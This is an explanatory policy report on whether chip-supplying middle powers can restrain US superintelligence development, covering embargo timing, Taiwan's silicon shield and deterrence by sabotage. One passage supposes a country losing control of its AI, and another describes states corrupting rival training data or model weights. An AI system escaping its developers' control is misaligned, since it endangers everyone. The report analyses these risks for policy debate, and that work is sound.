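The research organisation Forethought expects American companies to develop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and fears that other countries will then have no say in their own affairs. It wants middle powers to keep supplying the United States with chips as long as American companies sell these countries their best models on the same commercial terms that American customers get, with comparable access for the countries' armed forces. If Washington refused, the suppliers would sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. Forethought concedes that few politicians would consider this today.

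Access to AI models might be enough to keep supplier countries prosperous, because AI creates most of its value when combined with factories, skilled workers and customers, and most of those are outside the United States. Competition between AI companies would also keep model prices down, whereas a company with a monopoly could keep most of the gains.

The United States could also take the chips for years and then withdraw its suppliers' access once it no longer needed them. To prevent this, Forethought suggests shut-off switches that would let allies disable American data centres, an idea it credits to the AI Futures Project. Unlike an embargo, the switches would work on chips already installed. But they would also give foreign governments, and any hacker who broke into the system, power over some of the United States' most valuable infrastructure. Forethought expects the demand for switches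 to come late, after governments have understood what is at stake, and by then the United States may need its suppliers less.

As a last safeguard, the middle powers would demand that any superintelligence be trained to refuse to help crush other countries. Forethought acknowledges that this would work only if the United States could not retrain or replace the AI, which outsiders would have to verify along with the original training.

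An earlier essay, Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), gives an economic reason to think that Washington needs its allies. It supposes that advanced AI makes growth speed up as an economy gets larger:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

If an economy's growth rate is proportional to its current output, a larger economy grows faster and its lead widens. But countries that trade freely grow as a single bloc, so a country can outgrow the rest only if it starts with more than half of world output. The United States has about a quarter, but together with its allies it has more than half.

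AI could raise the United States' own share of world output above half. Losing its suppliers would still hurt, since it would have to rediscover what ASML has learned. But if an end to trade cut every country's output to a third of its previous level, the United States would still have more than half of the total. If output were doubling every year or faster, it might accept a short slump in return for lasting dominance.

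Forethought finds it more convincing that other countries would keep up by copying the leader's technology. It concludes that one country could outgrow the rest of the world only through a large, coordinated effort to block copying, and that the most likely such effort is the United States and its allies shutting out authoritarian states. In that case, the supplier countries would share in the lead instead of checking it. RAND describes a similar split in the wider debate, between people who expect rivals to imitate and invest until an early lead erodes and people who think a leader could make its lead permanent.

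### Using supply to stop superintelligence altogether

*How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a coalition to stop anyone, including the superpowers, from building superintelligence. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and stop buying their AI services. As a country crossed agreed limits on AI research, members would jointly impose sanctions, then an embargo, then complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, they could claim a right of self-defence.

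The agreement would take effect once its members had 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. The five main supplier countries have about 11% of output and under 4% of the population. With the rest of the European Union they would pass the economic threshold, but they would need a country as populous as India to pass the population threshold. The paper expresses the hope that a superpower would eventually join, since it could then turn the whole coalition against its rival.

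The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) prefers an agreement that starts with the superpowers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt to dangerous AI development that would leave people free to use today's AI. States would ban training above a set amount of computing power and gather their AI chips in monitored data centres. MIRI argues that the agreement could work even if some countries refused to sign, as long as its members controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing.

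Such a regime depends on chips coming from a few places. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, therefore wants governments to keep the chip supply chain concentrated and to limit chipmaking equipment to countries likely to accept future inspections. The supply chain is unusually easy to watch because so few companies are involved. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, counts only one to three companies at many steps of the AI supply chain, compared with six to 59 manufacturers worldwide for each of the nuclear-related goods that governments control. Belfield would let a country import advanced chips only if international inspectors had certified its AI regulation.

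Keeping production concentrated would also make a war over Taiwan more damaging, and governments that subsidise factories at home to reduce that risk are working against Barnett's advice. Concentration also gives power to whoever can command the suppliers, which for now is mainly the US government. Barnett's argument is therefore a much stronger case for a restraint that the United States has agreed to than for one that its suppliers impose on it.

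### What ASML was worth in talks with Washington

The best test so far is the 2022 to 2024 negotiation over ASML's sales to China. Dylan's *Challenges to Chokepoints* uses interviews with former senior American and Dutch officials to examine whether ASML gave the Dutch any influence over the result.

Some of the history suggests that supplier countries have restrained the United States. Washington restricted its own toolmakers first, which a Commerce Department official called a "down payment" on what it wanted from its allies. The Dutch then took months to introduce their own rules and licensed ASML to keep shipping to China until January 2024. But Washington wanted its October 2022 controls anyway, and the two governments had agreed the timetable in advance. When American officials discovered how much ASML was shipping, the Dutch government revoked some of the licences early.

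Washington could have imposed the limits itself from the start, using its foreign direct product rule. Former officials said they had held back mainly to protect their alliances, and partly because foreign companies might stop using American parts. None mentioned fearing that the Dutch would retaliate by withholding ASML's machines.

ASML's American ties help explain why. It makes EUV machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy, builds the light source in San Diego, develops inspection tools in San Jose and has a large research site in Connecticut. If the Dutch stopped deliveries, Washington could stop ASML, and it could then move on to finance or defence. Dylan concludes that a middle power has leverage only if

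- the leading country cannot easily replace what it supplies;
- losing the supply would cost the leader more than it costs the supplier;
- the supplier can withstand the leader's retaliation for long enough.

ASML meets only the first condition. But the case is weaker evidence than it looks, because the talks were about some of ASML's sales to China, and the Dutch had little reason to threaten America's chip supply over those sales. A government that thought its independence was at stake might accept far greater losses, but it would still need the American parts.

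The other suppliers have similar problems.

| Country | What it could withhold | When US accelerator supply would fall | What holds it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Advanced logic chips and packaging | After two to four months | Needs US arms, helium and fuel |
| South Korea | Over 80% of high-bandwidth memory | Within months | Hosts US troops; uses US chipmaking tools |
| Japan | Silicon wafers, photoresist | When factories' stocks run out | Hosts US troops; would also halt Taiwan and South Korea |
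| Netherlands | EUV machines | After years | American parts; NATO |
| Germany | Optics and lasers for EUV machines | After years | American laser component; NATO; hosts US troops |

Taiwan could act fastest, but it depends on the United States for protection from China, so it could hardly threaten to supply China instead. The Netherlands and Germany are safer from China but would have to wait years for a cut-off to take full effect. South Korea comes closest to being able to both act quickly and choose its partners, though it relies on American forces for protection from North Korea.

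### Acting together

A single supplier could stop accelerator production if buyers had no substitute for its product, so the suppliers would need each other mainly to spread the harm from retaliation. Washington could offer one of them a private deal, such as lower tariffs or more chips, and leave the others to face the retaliation.

European governments have struggled to agree even on friendly arrangements with Washington. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) says that the European Union joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group, only in late June 2026, after France had opposed it. The group now has 24 signatories. In August Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter telling countries they could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The main target was a new Chinese-led AI organisation, but the wording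 could also cover a coalition of suppliers. It is unclear whether the department sent the letter.

Brookings advises supplier countries against using their chokepoints as pressure at all. It expects Washington to respond to even a mild joint effort by threatening licence conditions on AI chips, tighter rules for cloud customers, tariffs on chip equipment or weaker security ties. It would rather the suppliers made America's dependence on them more visible, which would give both sides a reason to hold back.

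Chatham House, a London think tank, recommends a milder bargain, in which countries trade their specialised products for contracts with AI companies that guarantee long-term access to models. The US government exposed the weakness of this idea in the summer of 2026, when it overrode one company's promises to its customers.

### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed licences to provide its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person, including those living in the United States. Anthropic had no way to check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. It restored them on 1 July, after the government lifted the controls.

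*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning and had no claim under their contracts. The US government was reportedly concerned about the models' ability to find security flaws and does not seem to have been seeking concessions. But the order showed that Washington can cut off access to a model within days, whereas a supplier's embargo takes months to reduce accelerator deliveries.

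A country that loses access to American models can turn to open-weight ones, which can't be withdrawn once downloaded. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best open model six to seven months behind the closed ones in hacking ability, which is also a rough guide to how well a model can help defenders. However, the leading open models are Chinese, and running them requires chips. Japan's main industrial AI project, Noetra, plans to use about 27,500 of Nvidia's newest accelerators, so it would depend on Washington even if it used no American models.

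The order also hurt American customers and gave foreign governments a reason to look for alternatives. Repeating it would weaken American leverage, much as China's mineral embargoes have encouraged rival producers.

### How long a cut-off takes to work

Suppose the suppliers stopped all deliveries to the leader on the same day. The leader would keep its installed compute while a rival kept adding to its own. If the leader has N times as much compute as the rival, and the rival's grows g-fold a year, the rival draws level after

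months = 12 × ln(N) / ln(g)

With N = 5 and g = 2.5, the answer is 12 × 1.61 / 0.92, or about 21 months.

The 2.5 comes from Epoch AI, which finds that the amount of computing power added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The installed total can grow at a different rate. Epoch AI estimates that it tripled in 2025, and Stanford's AI institute (Stanford HAI, 2026) estimates that it has grown an average of 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total will eventually grow at that rate too.

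The table gives the number of months for other assumptions.

| Rival's compute at the start | Grows 1.5-fold a year | Grows 2.5-fold a year | Grows 3.3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half of the leader's | 21 | 9 | 7 |
| One fifth | 48 | 21 | 16 |
| One seventh | 58 | 25 | 20 |
| One fourteenth | 78 | 35 | 27 |

China's position is roughly one fifth if the chips it rents abroad count, and one seventh if they do not. Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's AI compute, which excludes smuggled chips, implies one fourteenth.

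The slowest growth rate may be the most realistic for China. Huawei's expected output for 2026 would increase the computing power that ChinaTalk counts inside the country by about half. If the suppliers cut off the United States and kept their controls on China, China would therefore need at least four years to catch up, unless its factories expanded quickly.

How long a rival would need to catch up also depends on which supplier acts. After a halt at TSMC, chips already in production would keep arriving for about four months. If both countries' compute had been growing at the same rate, each month of deliveries would delay the rival by a month, so catching up would take 25 months instead of 21. If ASML stopped selling machines, the leader would keep adding compute even if foundries' output never rose again, and a rival that started with a fifth of the leader's compute would need about 39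 months to catch up.

Old chips wear out too slowly to shorten the 21 months much. OpenAI rents most of its chips under long contracts and uses them for several years, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. If the leader lost a tenth of its compute each year, the period would shrink to 19 months.

The leader could also move its chips to more important work. Epoch AI notes that leading AI developers use only a minority of the world's AI compute. If the top American company had 10% of the world's total and the United States as a whole had 72%, the government could increase that company's share sevenfold without buying more chips. That would be enough for about 17 months of growth at OpenAI's recent rate of roughly fourfold a year. Other users would lose compute, but an American government that thought it was close to a decisive lead might accept that.

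Supplying China instead, the threat Forethought describes, would work much faster. If China started with a fifth of America's compute and received every chip that would have gone to the United States, it would match America's compute in about seven months. In practice it would take longer, because TSMC could not simply ship Nvidia's designs to Chinese buyers, and switching its factories to Chinese designs would take a year or more. China would also become the new leader, and the suppliers would then have to restrain it.

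### Software progress on a fixed stock of chips

The leader's software would keep improving while the leader waited for chips. If software efficiency rose sixfold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, 21 months of progress would be equivalent to having 23 times as many chips. Barnett cites estimates from threefold to 60-fold a year, which would put the gain over the same period between sevenfold and more than a thousandfold. The highest rates apply to followers, however, and probably overstate what a leader could achieve.

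If the rival's software improves as fast as the leader's, the two gains cancel and the rival still catches up after 21 months. But if its methods are always six months behind the leader's, it needs another 2.4 times as much computing power to compensate, and catching up takes about 33 months.

AI that speeds up its own development could make the cut-off ineffective. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

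Suppose such help speeds up the leader's software progress but the rival's stays at sixfold a year. The rival's total gain is then 6 × 2.5 = 15-fold a year. Without new chips, the leader needs software gains of 15-fold a year to keep pace.

| Speed-up in the leader's software research | Leader's yearly gain | When the rival draws level |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6-fold | 21 months |
| 25% | 9.4-fold | 41 months |
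| 51% or more | 15-fold or more | Never |
| 100% | 36-fold | Never, and the gap widens |

METR's estimate is well above 51%, but it does not show that a cut-off would already fail. Anthropic's computing power was growing quickly during the period METR studied, and researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have to run fewer experiments. Rivals can also copy the leader's methods and train on its outputs. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the acceleration would continue without new chips.

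A cut-off would restrict the use of AI more than its development. Epoch AI finds that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew only 2.6-fold. A rival with a fifth of the leader's capacity would catch up in 13 months if its capacity grew 4.6-fold a year and the leader's did not grow. Catching up would take longer if software improvements let the leader do more with its older chips.

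### When suppliers would have to act

For a rival to catch up before the lead becomes decisive, a halt at TSMC would have to begin about 25 months earlier, under the 2.5-fold assumption. If the lead might become decisive at the end of 2028, Taiwan would have to stop deliveries by November 2026, and the Netherlands would have to stop selling chipmaking machines more than a year before that. Both would also need to act before AI sped up the leader's research by half in a way that rivals couldn't match.

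Supplier governments would then have to decide on an embargo based on a forecast. Barnett argues that there is no clear point of no return, because nobody knows what a model will be able to do before a company trains it, or how many untracked chips are too many. The embargo would immediately ruin some of the supplier's best companies and break its alliance with the United States over something the United States had not yet done and might never do. A parliament would be unlikely to approve it.

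By the time the danger was obvious, the leader would have more chips, more advanced weapons and perhaps factories of its own. A country that believed it was within months of a decisive lead would also accept heavy losses for it. Forethought therefore wants middle powers to press their demands continuously, starting with small ones, such as the right to see how the US government's AI systems are supposed to behave.

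Suppliers are better placed to make small demands, which they can back with small threats. If the leader's compute would otherwise grow 2.5-fold a year, a six-month halt would leave it with 37% less than it had planned, and a one-year halt with 60% less. Investors would react long before any rival caught up. South Korea or Taiwan could plausibly threaten a delay of a few weeks to secure guaranteed access to models or a role in inspections, as long as the United States thought the concession would do it less harm than the delay. Neither could use such a threat to make the United States give up a lead it considered vital to its security.

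## Whether dependence prevents war or sabotage

Supply chains might discourage governments from going to war even if no supplier threatens an embargo, because a war would cut off goods that both sides need. But dependence on those goods might also give a government a reason to attack, if it expects to lose them anyway or thinks it can seize them.

### Why trade might prevent war

The classical argument is that war interrupts trade, so a government that earns a lot from trading with a rival has more reason to settle disputes peacefully. This is hard to test because friendly countries also tend to trade more. To isolate the effect of trade, *The "Peace Dividend" of International Trade* uses improvements in air transport relative to shipping, which raised trade between some countries more than others for reasons unrelated to their politics. The extra trade made military conflict between 1962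 and 2014 less likely and less intense. That is an average across many pairs of countries, few of which had a dispute as serious as the one over Taiwan.

Heavy trade has also come before major wars, as it did between Britain and Germany in 1914. Dale Copeland's *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) explains this by arguing that leaders care more about the trade they expect in future than about the trade they have now. A simple version of the argument is

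value of staying at peace = p × B − (1 − p) × C

where B is the benefit of trade, C is the damage from being cut off, and p is the leaders' estimate of the chance that trade will continue. If B is 100 and C is 150, peace is worth 75 when p is 0.9 but −25 when p is 0.5. If the country is more dependent and C is 300, the values are 60 and −100. Dependence therefore makes leaders cautious while they trust their suppliers and more willing to fight once they don't.

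Stephen Brooks's *Producing Security* (2005) argues that an invader gains less from conquest now that companies spread production across many countries, because capturing a factory doesn't capture the foreign suppliers it needs. Brooks thinks this makes war between great powers less likely, though he is less optimistic about poorer countries. IGCC's *How economic interdependence shapes international security* points out that most statistical studies cannot test the idea well, because they count total trade in finished goods and ignore trade in parts.

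### The oil embargo of 1941

The best-known case of a cut-off followed by war is the American oil embargo on Japan. Japan was fighting in China and bought about 80% of its oil from the United States. In July 1941, as Japan moved to occupy southern Indochina, President Roosevelt froze Japanese assets in the United States. Britain and the Dutch East Indies took similar steps. Japan could no longer pay for most of its oil, and it had enough in stock for roughly 18 months to two years. On 7 December it attacked Pearl Harbor, and within weeks its troops were seizing oil fields in South-East Asia.

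The case fits Copeland's theory closely. Japan's leaders expected no more American oil on terms they could accept, and every month of waiting would leave their navy weaker. Japan's oil stocks delayed the damage, but they also gave the country time when it could still fight.

Historians disagree about what Roosevelt intended. Irvine Anderson argued in 1975 that officials turned a flexible freeze into a full embargo by refusing to release money for oil that Japan still had permission to buy. Waldo Heinrichs, in *Threshold of War* (1988), thinks Roosevelt imposed the embargo deliberately, to discourage Japan from attacking the Soviet Union. If Anderson is right, a government can carry out a far harsher threat than its leader intended.

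Historians disagree about whether the American oil embargo of 1941 caused the war with Japan. Japan's leaders had resolved on 2 July, before the United States froze Japan's assets, to expand southwards even at the risk of war with Britain and the United States. The embargo may therefore have affected the timing of Japan's attack more than the decision to attack. In November, American officials drafted an offer to supply limited oil for three months if Japan left southern Indochina. Washington dropped the idea and demanded that Japan withdraw from China and all of Indochina. Nobody knows whether the smaller offer would have prevented the attack.

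Pham and Scholten draw a different lesson from Japan. Oil comes out of the ground, so an army can end a shortage by conquering an oil field. This worked for Japan only for a while, because American submarines later sank the tankers carrying the oil home.

### Taiwan's chips as protection

*Beyond the Silicon Shield* (2026) estimates that Taiwan produces only about a fifth of the world's chips but most of the advanced ones. The journalist Craig Addison called this industry a "silicon shield". The usual argument is that China will not attack Taiwan because it needs the chips, and that the United States will defend Taiwan for the same reason.

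Pham and Scholten think Taiwan is protected by TSMC's reliance on foreign suppliers, rather than by its chip production alone. TSMC's factories cannot run without Dutch machines, German optics, American design software and Japanese chemicals. If TSMC could make advanced chips using only Taiwanese inputs, they argue, China would have a reason to invade, since it could capture the factories and reach the technological frontier at once. They compare the foreign suppliers to a *testudo*, the Roman formation in which soldiers interlocked their shields. ASML and TSMC can also reportedly disable the most advanced lithography machines remotely after an invasion.

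*Complex global value chains and economic interdependence* (2026) examines all international crises and whether they escalated. It uses qualitative comparative analysis, which records whether each case has certain features and looks for combinations that regularly accompany an outcome. A 2023 conference paper of the same title defines the study's new feature as the foreign inputs contained in traded goods. The study concludes that complex supply chains are "on the whole" pacifying, but its method does not estimate how much they reduce the risk of war.

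The study also cannot show how many disputes supply chains kept from becoming crises, because it starts with crises. The chip industry serves as an example of the mechanism, but nobody can yet say whether chips are the reason China has not invaded Taiwan.

The argument is strongest on what China would gain. Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint, opposes an American commitment to defend Taiwan, yet it agrees that the captured factories would be a "hollow prize". But Chinese engineers could still take apart dozens of ASML's best machines, and disabling the software would not destroy the mirrors or the mechanical parts. That might help China build its own EUV machine some years sooner, even if the factories never produced another chip.

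### Objections

China might invade Taiwan even if it would not profit from doing so. Its government has claimed the island since 1949, long before Taiwan made chips. Defense Priorities considers the shield a weak deterrent because Beijing may accept enormous economic costs if it fears losing the chance of unification. Pham and Scholten quote Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, as saying that "nobody can control TSMC by force". But Liu also told the *New York Times* that "China will not not invade Taiwan because of semiconductors", according to the Taipei Times. Together, his remarks suggest that an invader could not use TSMC's factories, but that this would not stop China from invading.

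China could also blockade Taiwan instead of invading. A blockade doesn't require China to run the factories, and Beijing could adjust it from day to day, for example by letting chips out while delaying fuel. Taiwan keeps less than two weeks of liquefied natural gas, so its government might have to negotiate long before an embargo on chipmaking equipment did any harm in China. Pham and Scholten reply that suppliers could deter a blockade too, if they make clear which Chinese actions would trigger retaliation and which reversals they would reward. They concede that the deterrent works best against a full-scale attack.

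Export controls also weaken the shield, because a country that cannot buy the best chips loses less when production stops. China would still suffer, since its manufacturers put Taiwanese chips into phones, computers and cars. But the United States would lose far more AI computing power than China, because Huawei now relies mainly on mainland factories. Even then, China would probably need several years to catch up, but a Chinese leader who feared a decisive American lead might see the loss of TSMC as a benefit of war.

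### What a war would cost

Bloomberg Economics estimated in January 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost the world about $10 trillion. The table gives its estimates of first-year losses.

| Loss of GDP | War involving the United States | Blockade |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 40% | 12.2% |
| China | 16.7% | 8.9% |
| United States | 6.7% | 3.3% |
| World | 10.2% | 5% |

Other estimates vary widely because they measure different things. Rhodium Group calculated in 2022 that a blockade would put more than $2 trillion of economic activity at risk, not counting any sanctions or wider financial effects. RAND estimated in 2016 that a severe year-long war would cut China's GDP by 25% to 35% and America's by 5% to 10%.

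In every estimate that compares the two countries, China loses a much larger share of its economy than the United States. But the totals include lost shipping, investment and trade in other goods, so China would face much of the damage even if Taiwan made no chips. A government prepared to accept those losses might not be deterred by the additional losses from chips.

The suppliers would suffer too. The Dutch parliament's trade committee asked HCSS, a research institute in The Hague, to study the consequences of a conflict over Taiwan. In *Taiwan The Cost of conflict* (2024), HCSS expects the loss of chips and other components to affect critical sectors across the European Union. ASML sells almost as much to Taiwan as to China, and an invasion would stop the Taiwanese sales anyway, so cutting off China would account for about half of ASML's total loss.

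### New factories in the United States

Chip factories in the United States would reduce American losses if Taiwan's factories stopped. President Trump said in October 2026 that TSMC was investing $265 billion in Arizona and that the United States would soon have half of the world's chip capacity, according to Global Times. Taiwan's economics minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said he did not know how Trump had calculated this, and expected Taiwan's share to still be 70% to 80% in 2035. Both men must have meant advanced chips, since Taiwan makes only a fifth of all chips today.

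*TSMC to invest $100B more in US chip infrastructure* (Deutscher, 2026) reported in December that TSMC was adding another $100 billion. Trump may already have counted that money, since in October a Taipei city councillor who used to work at TSMC put the company's American plans at $165 billion.

The United States will remain more dependent on Taiwan than its spending on factories suggests. CEPA, a Washington think tank, expects most American-made wafers to keep depending on Taiwanese packaging, suppliers and know-how. Former White House official David Feith calls Taiwan's role in AI irreplaceable for the foreseeable future. He also warns that factory permits could limit Taiwanese companies' plans in America (Fan 2026, *Taiwan’s global AI role pivotal, US analyst says*). However, smaller suppliers may follow TSMC to America, and *Taiwan raising $4 billion to build industrial park in Texas*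 (Tom's Hardware) describes a project intended for them.

Pham and Scholten accept a TSMC factory in Arizona as insurance but oppose copying the whole supply chain in America, because a United States that no longer needed Taiwan's factories would have less reason to defend them. The Jamestown Foundation's *Star Hostage* likewise warns that Washington's support could weaken if TSMC lost its dominance. CSIS's *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War* takes a similar position on trade in general, defending narrow efforts to add backup suppliers but questioning broad decoupling.

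The same dependence could also pull the United States into a war it would otherwise avoid, a danger that Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, wants Washington to escape. More American factories would reduce both that danger and any advantage China could gain by destroying TSMC. Suppose US computing power would normally grow 2.5-fold in a year, and domestic factories could supply 30% of the new accelerators, including their memory and packaging. If production in Taiwan halted, US computing power would still grow 1.45-fold, about as fast as Huawei's output lets China's grow.

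*How Taiwan Is Turning Tech Supremacy Into a Security Shield* (Campbell, 2026) describes how Taiwan is relying on other technology as well as chips, including swarms of drones. The drones would make an invasion harder, and they would be just as valuable if chip production moved to Arizona.

### Deterrence by sabotage

A government that fears a rival's AI project could also threaten to damage it directly. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls deterrence through such threats "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear deterrence.

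Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a rival has two reasons to fear a country that races to build superintelligence. If the country succeeds, it may dominate everyone else, and if it loses control of the AI, everyone is in danger. Either fear gives the rival reason to intervene before the project is complete. If every country knows this, none can expect to finish a bid for dominance, so each has less reason to start one. Hendrycks and colleagues think this already describes relations between the AI superpowers.

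A state could escalate in stages:

1. spy on the developer's staff, messages and buildings;
2. secretly corrupt training data or model weights, or make chips fail more often;
3. openly attack data centres or their power plants with cyberweapons;
4. bomb or fire missiles at them;
5. threaten targets unrelated to AI.

The leading country would struggle to protect its data centres. Those above ground have no reliable defence against hypersonic missiles, and building them underground would take three to five times as long, during which rivals could sabotage the construction. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree not to defend their data centres against such attacks, much as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defences. They also recommend inspections, clear warnings about what would provoke each kind of attack, and placing data centres far from cities. American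 companies, however, are building nearly all their large AI data centres near cities.

The analogy with nuclear weapons is weakest on how a rival would know when to act. A missile launch is easy to see, but progress towards superintelligence is gradual and mostly happens inside software. Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment show how little of that progress outsiders can see. A rival would have to rely on spies or inspectors, and it might attack an ordinary project or miss a dangerous one. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could inspect code and report only whether a project breaks the rules, but they call the idea speculative.

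Sabotage is also a much weaker threat than nuclear retaliation. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges, but Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium. An AI developer can keep copies of its model weights and move work to other data centres. A leading country that expected a delay of a few months might take the risk, and its rival would then have to attack repeatedly.

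Heavier attacks would do more damage, but they are less plausible. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not attack, even though China had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Both likely leaders in AI have nuclear weapons today. Iran's drone strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf in 2026 show that a state will hit such targets during a war, but they are weak evidence that a state would start a war to stop an AI project.

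Chip factories could also be targets. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes the same form of deterrence and lists destroying chip supply chains among its most extreme measures. If the Chinese government wanted to slow American AI, TSMC's factories in Taiwan would be closer and less well defended than data centres in Texas. American dependence on Taiwan could then invite an attack on the island instead of preventing one.

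### Cutting off supplies or sabotaging projects

An embargo, covert sabotage and an open attack differ in how fast they work and how easily a government can undo them.

| | Supply cut-off | Covert sabotage | Open attack on data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main effect | Stops new chips or machines | Spoils training runs | Disables installed compute |
| Speed | Months to years | Days to months | Immediate |
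| Visibility | Public from the start | Target may suspect a fault | Obvious, though a cyberattack's source may not be |
| Reversibility | High, unless buyers have found substitutes | Partial, from backups | Low if hardware is destroyed |
| Risk of escalation | Low at first, higher as stocks run down | Moderate if discovered | High, especially after a missile strike |

An embargo works slowly, so both governments have time to negotiate, and the supplier can resume deliveries without anyone having died. But the target also has time to stockpile or to attack while it is still strong, as Japan did in 1941 after the United States cut off its oil. Sabotage can disable computing power the leading country already has, which makes it the more useful threat when the lead is nearly decisive.

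Secrecy makes sabotage less useful as a deterrent. Training runs often go wrong without interference, so the target may never realise that a rival was responsible. That lowers the risk of escalation, but an attack the target doesn't notice can't persuade it to change course. To deter the target, the saboteur has to reveal some of what it can do, and the target can then repair the weakness.

A government could start with an embargo and keep sabotage in reserve. The target might read the embargo as the first step towards an attack and prepare to strike first, so the plan would work only if the government also gave the clear warnings that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend.

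### When a supply threat deters

Suppose a government wants something worth V to it, and losing its supplies would cost it L. If q is the chance of a cut-off if it goes ahead, and r is the chance of a cut-off if it holds back, it has reason to hold back when

(q − r) × L > V

If L is 100, V is 40, q is 0.7 and r is 0.1, the left side is 60 and the threat works. If r rises to 0.5, the left side falls to 20 and the threat fails, even though the supplier is just as likely to punish defiance as before.

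The target has to believe that the threat is likely to be carried out. Suppliers would probably stop serving captured factories in Taiwan, because Washington could order many of them to stop and they would already have lost their Taiwanese customers. A blockade is a harder case, because each government would have to decide how much interference with shipping justified giving up its country's sales to China.

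Losses count towards L only if the target expects them before it has what it wants or while it still needs the goods. Withholding new lithography machines would do little harm during a six-week blockade. Stopping photoresist or software support would hurt sooner, though China could prepare by stockpiling and training its own engineers.

Finally, the supplier has to lift the cut-off, or never impose it, if the target complies. China cannot buy EUV machines whether or not it attacks Taiwan, so for those machines q and r are both close to 1 and the threat adds almost no deterrence. The allies' remaining leverage comes from what China can still buy, such as older lithography machines, spare parts, chemicals and design software. This is another reason for the narrow controls that Pham and Scholten prefer. They would also add expiry dates to the controls.

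Their advice has a drawback, because the goods that give the allies leverage also help China make better chips. Pham and Scholten acknowledge that their case assumes the danger of war is spread over many years. Someone who expects war soon might prefer to deny China as much technology as possible now. Congress faces this choice with the MATCH Act, which would leave the allies less to withhold in a crisis over Taiwan.
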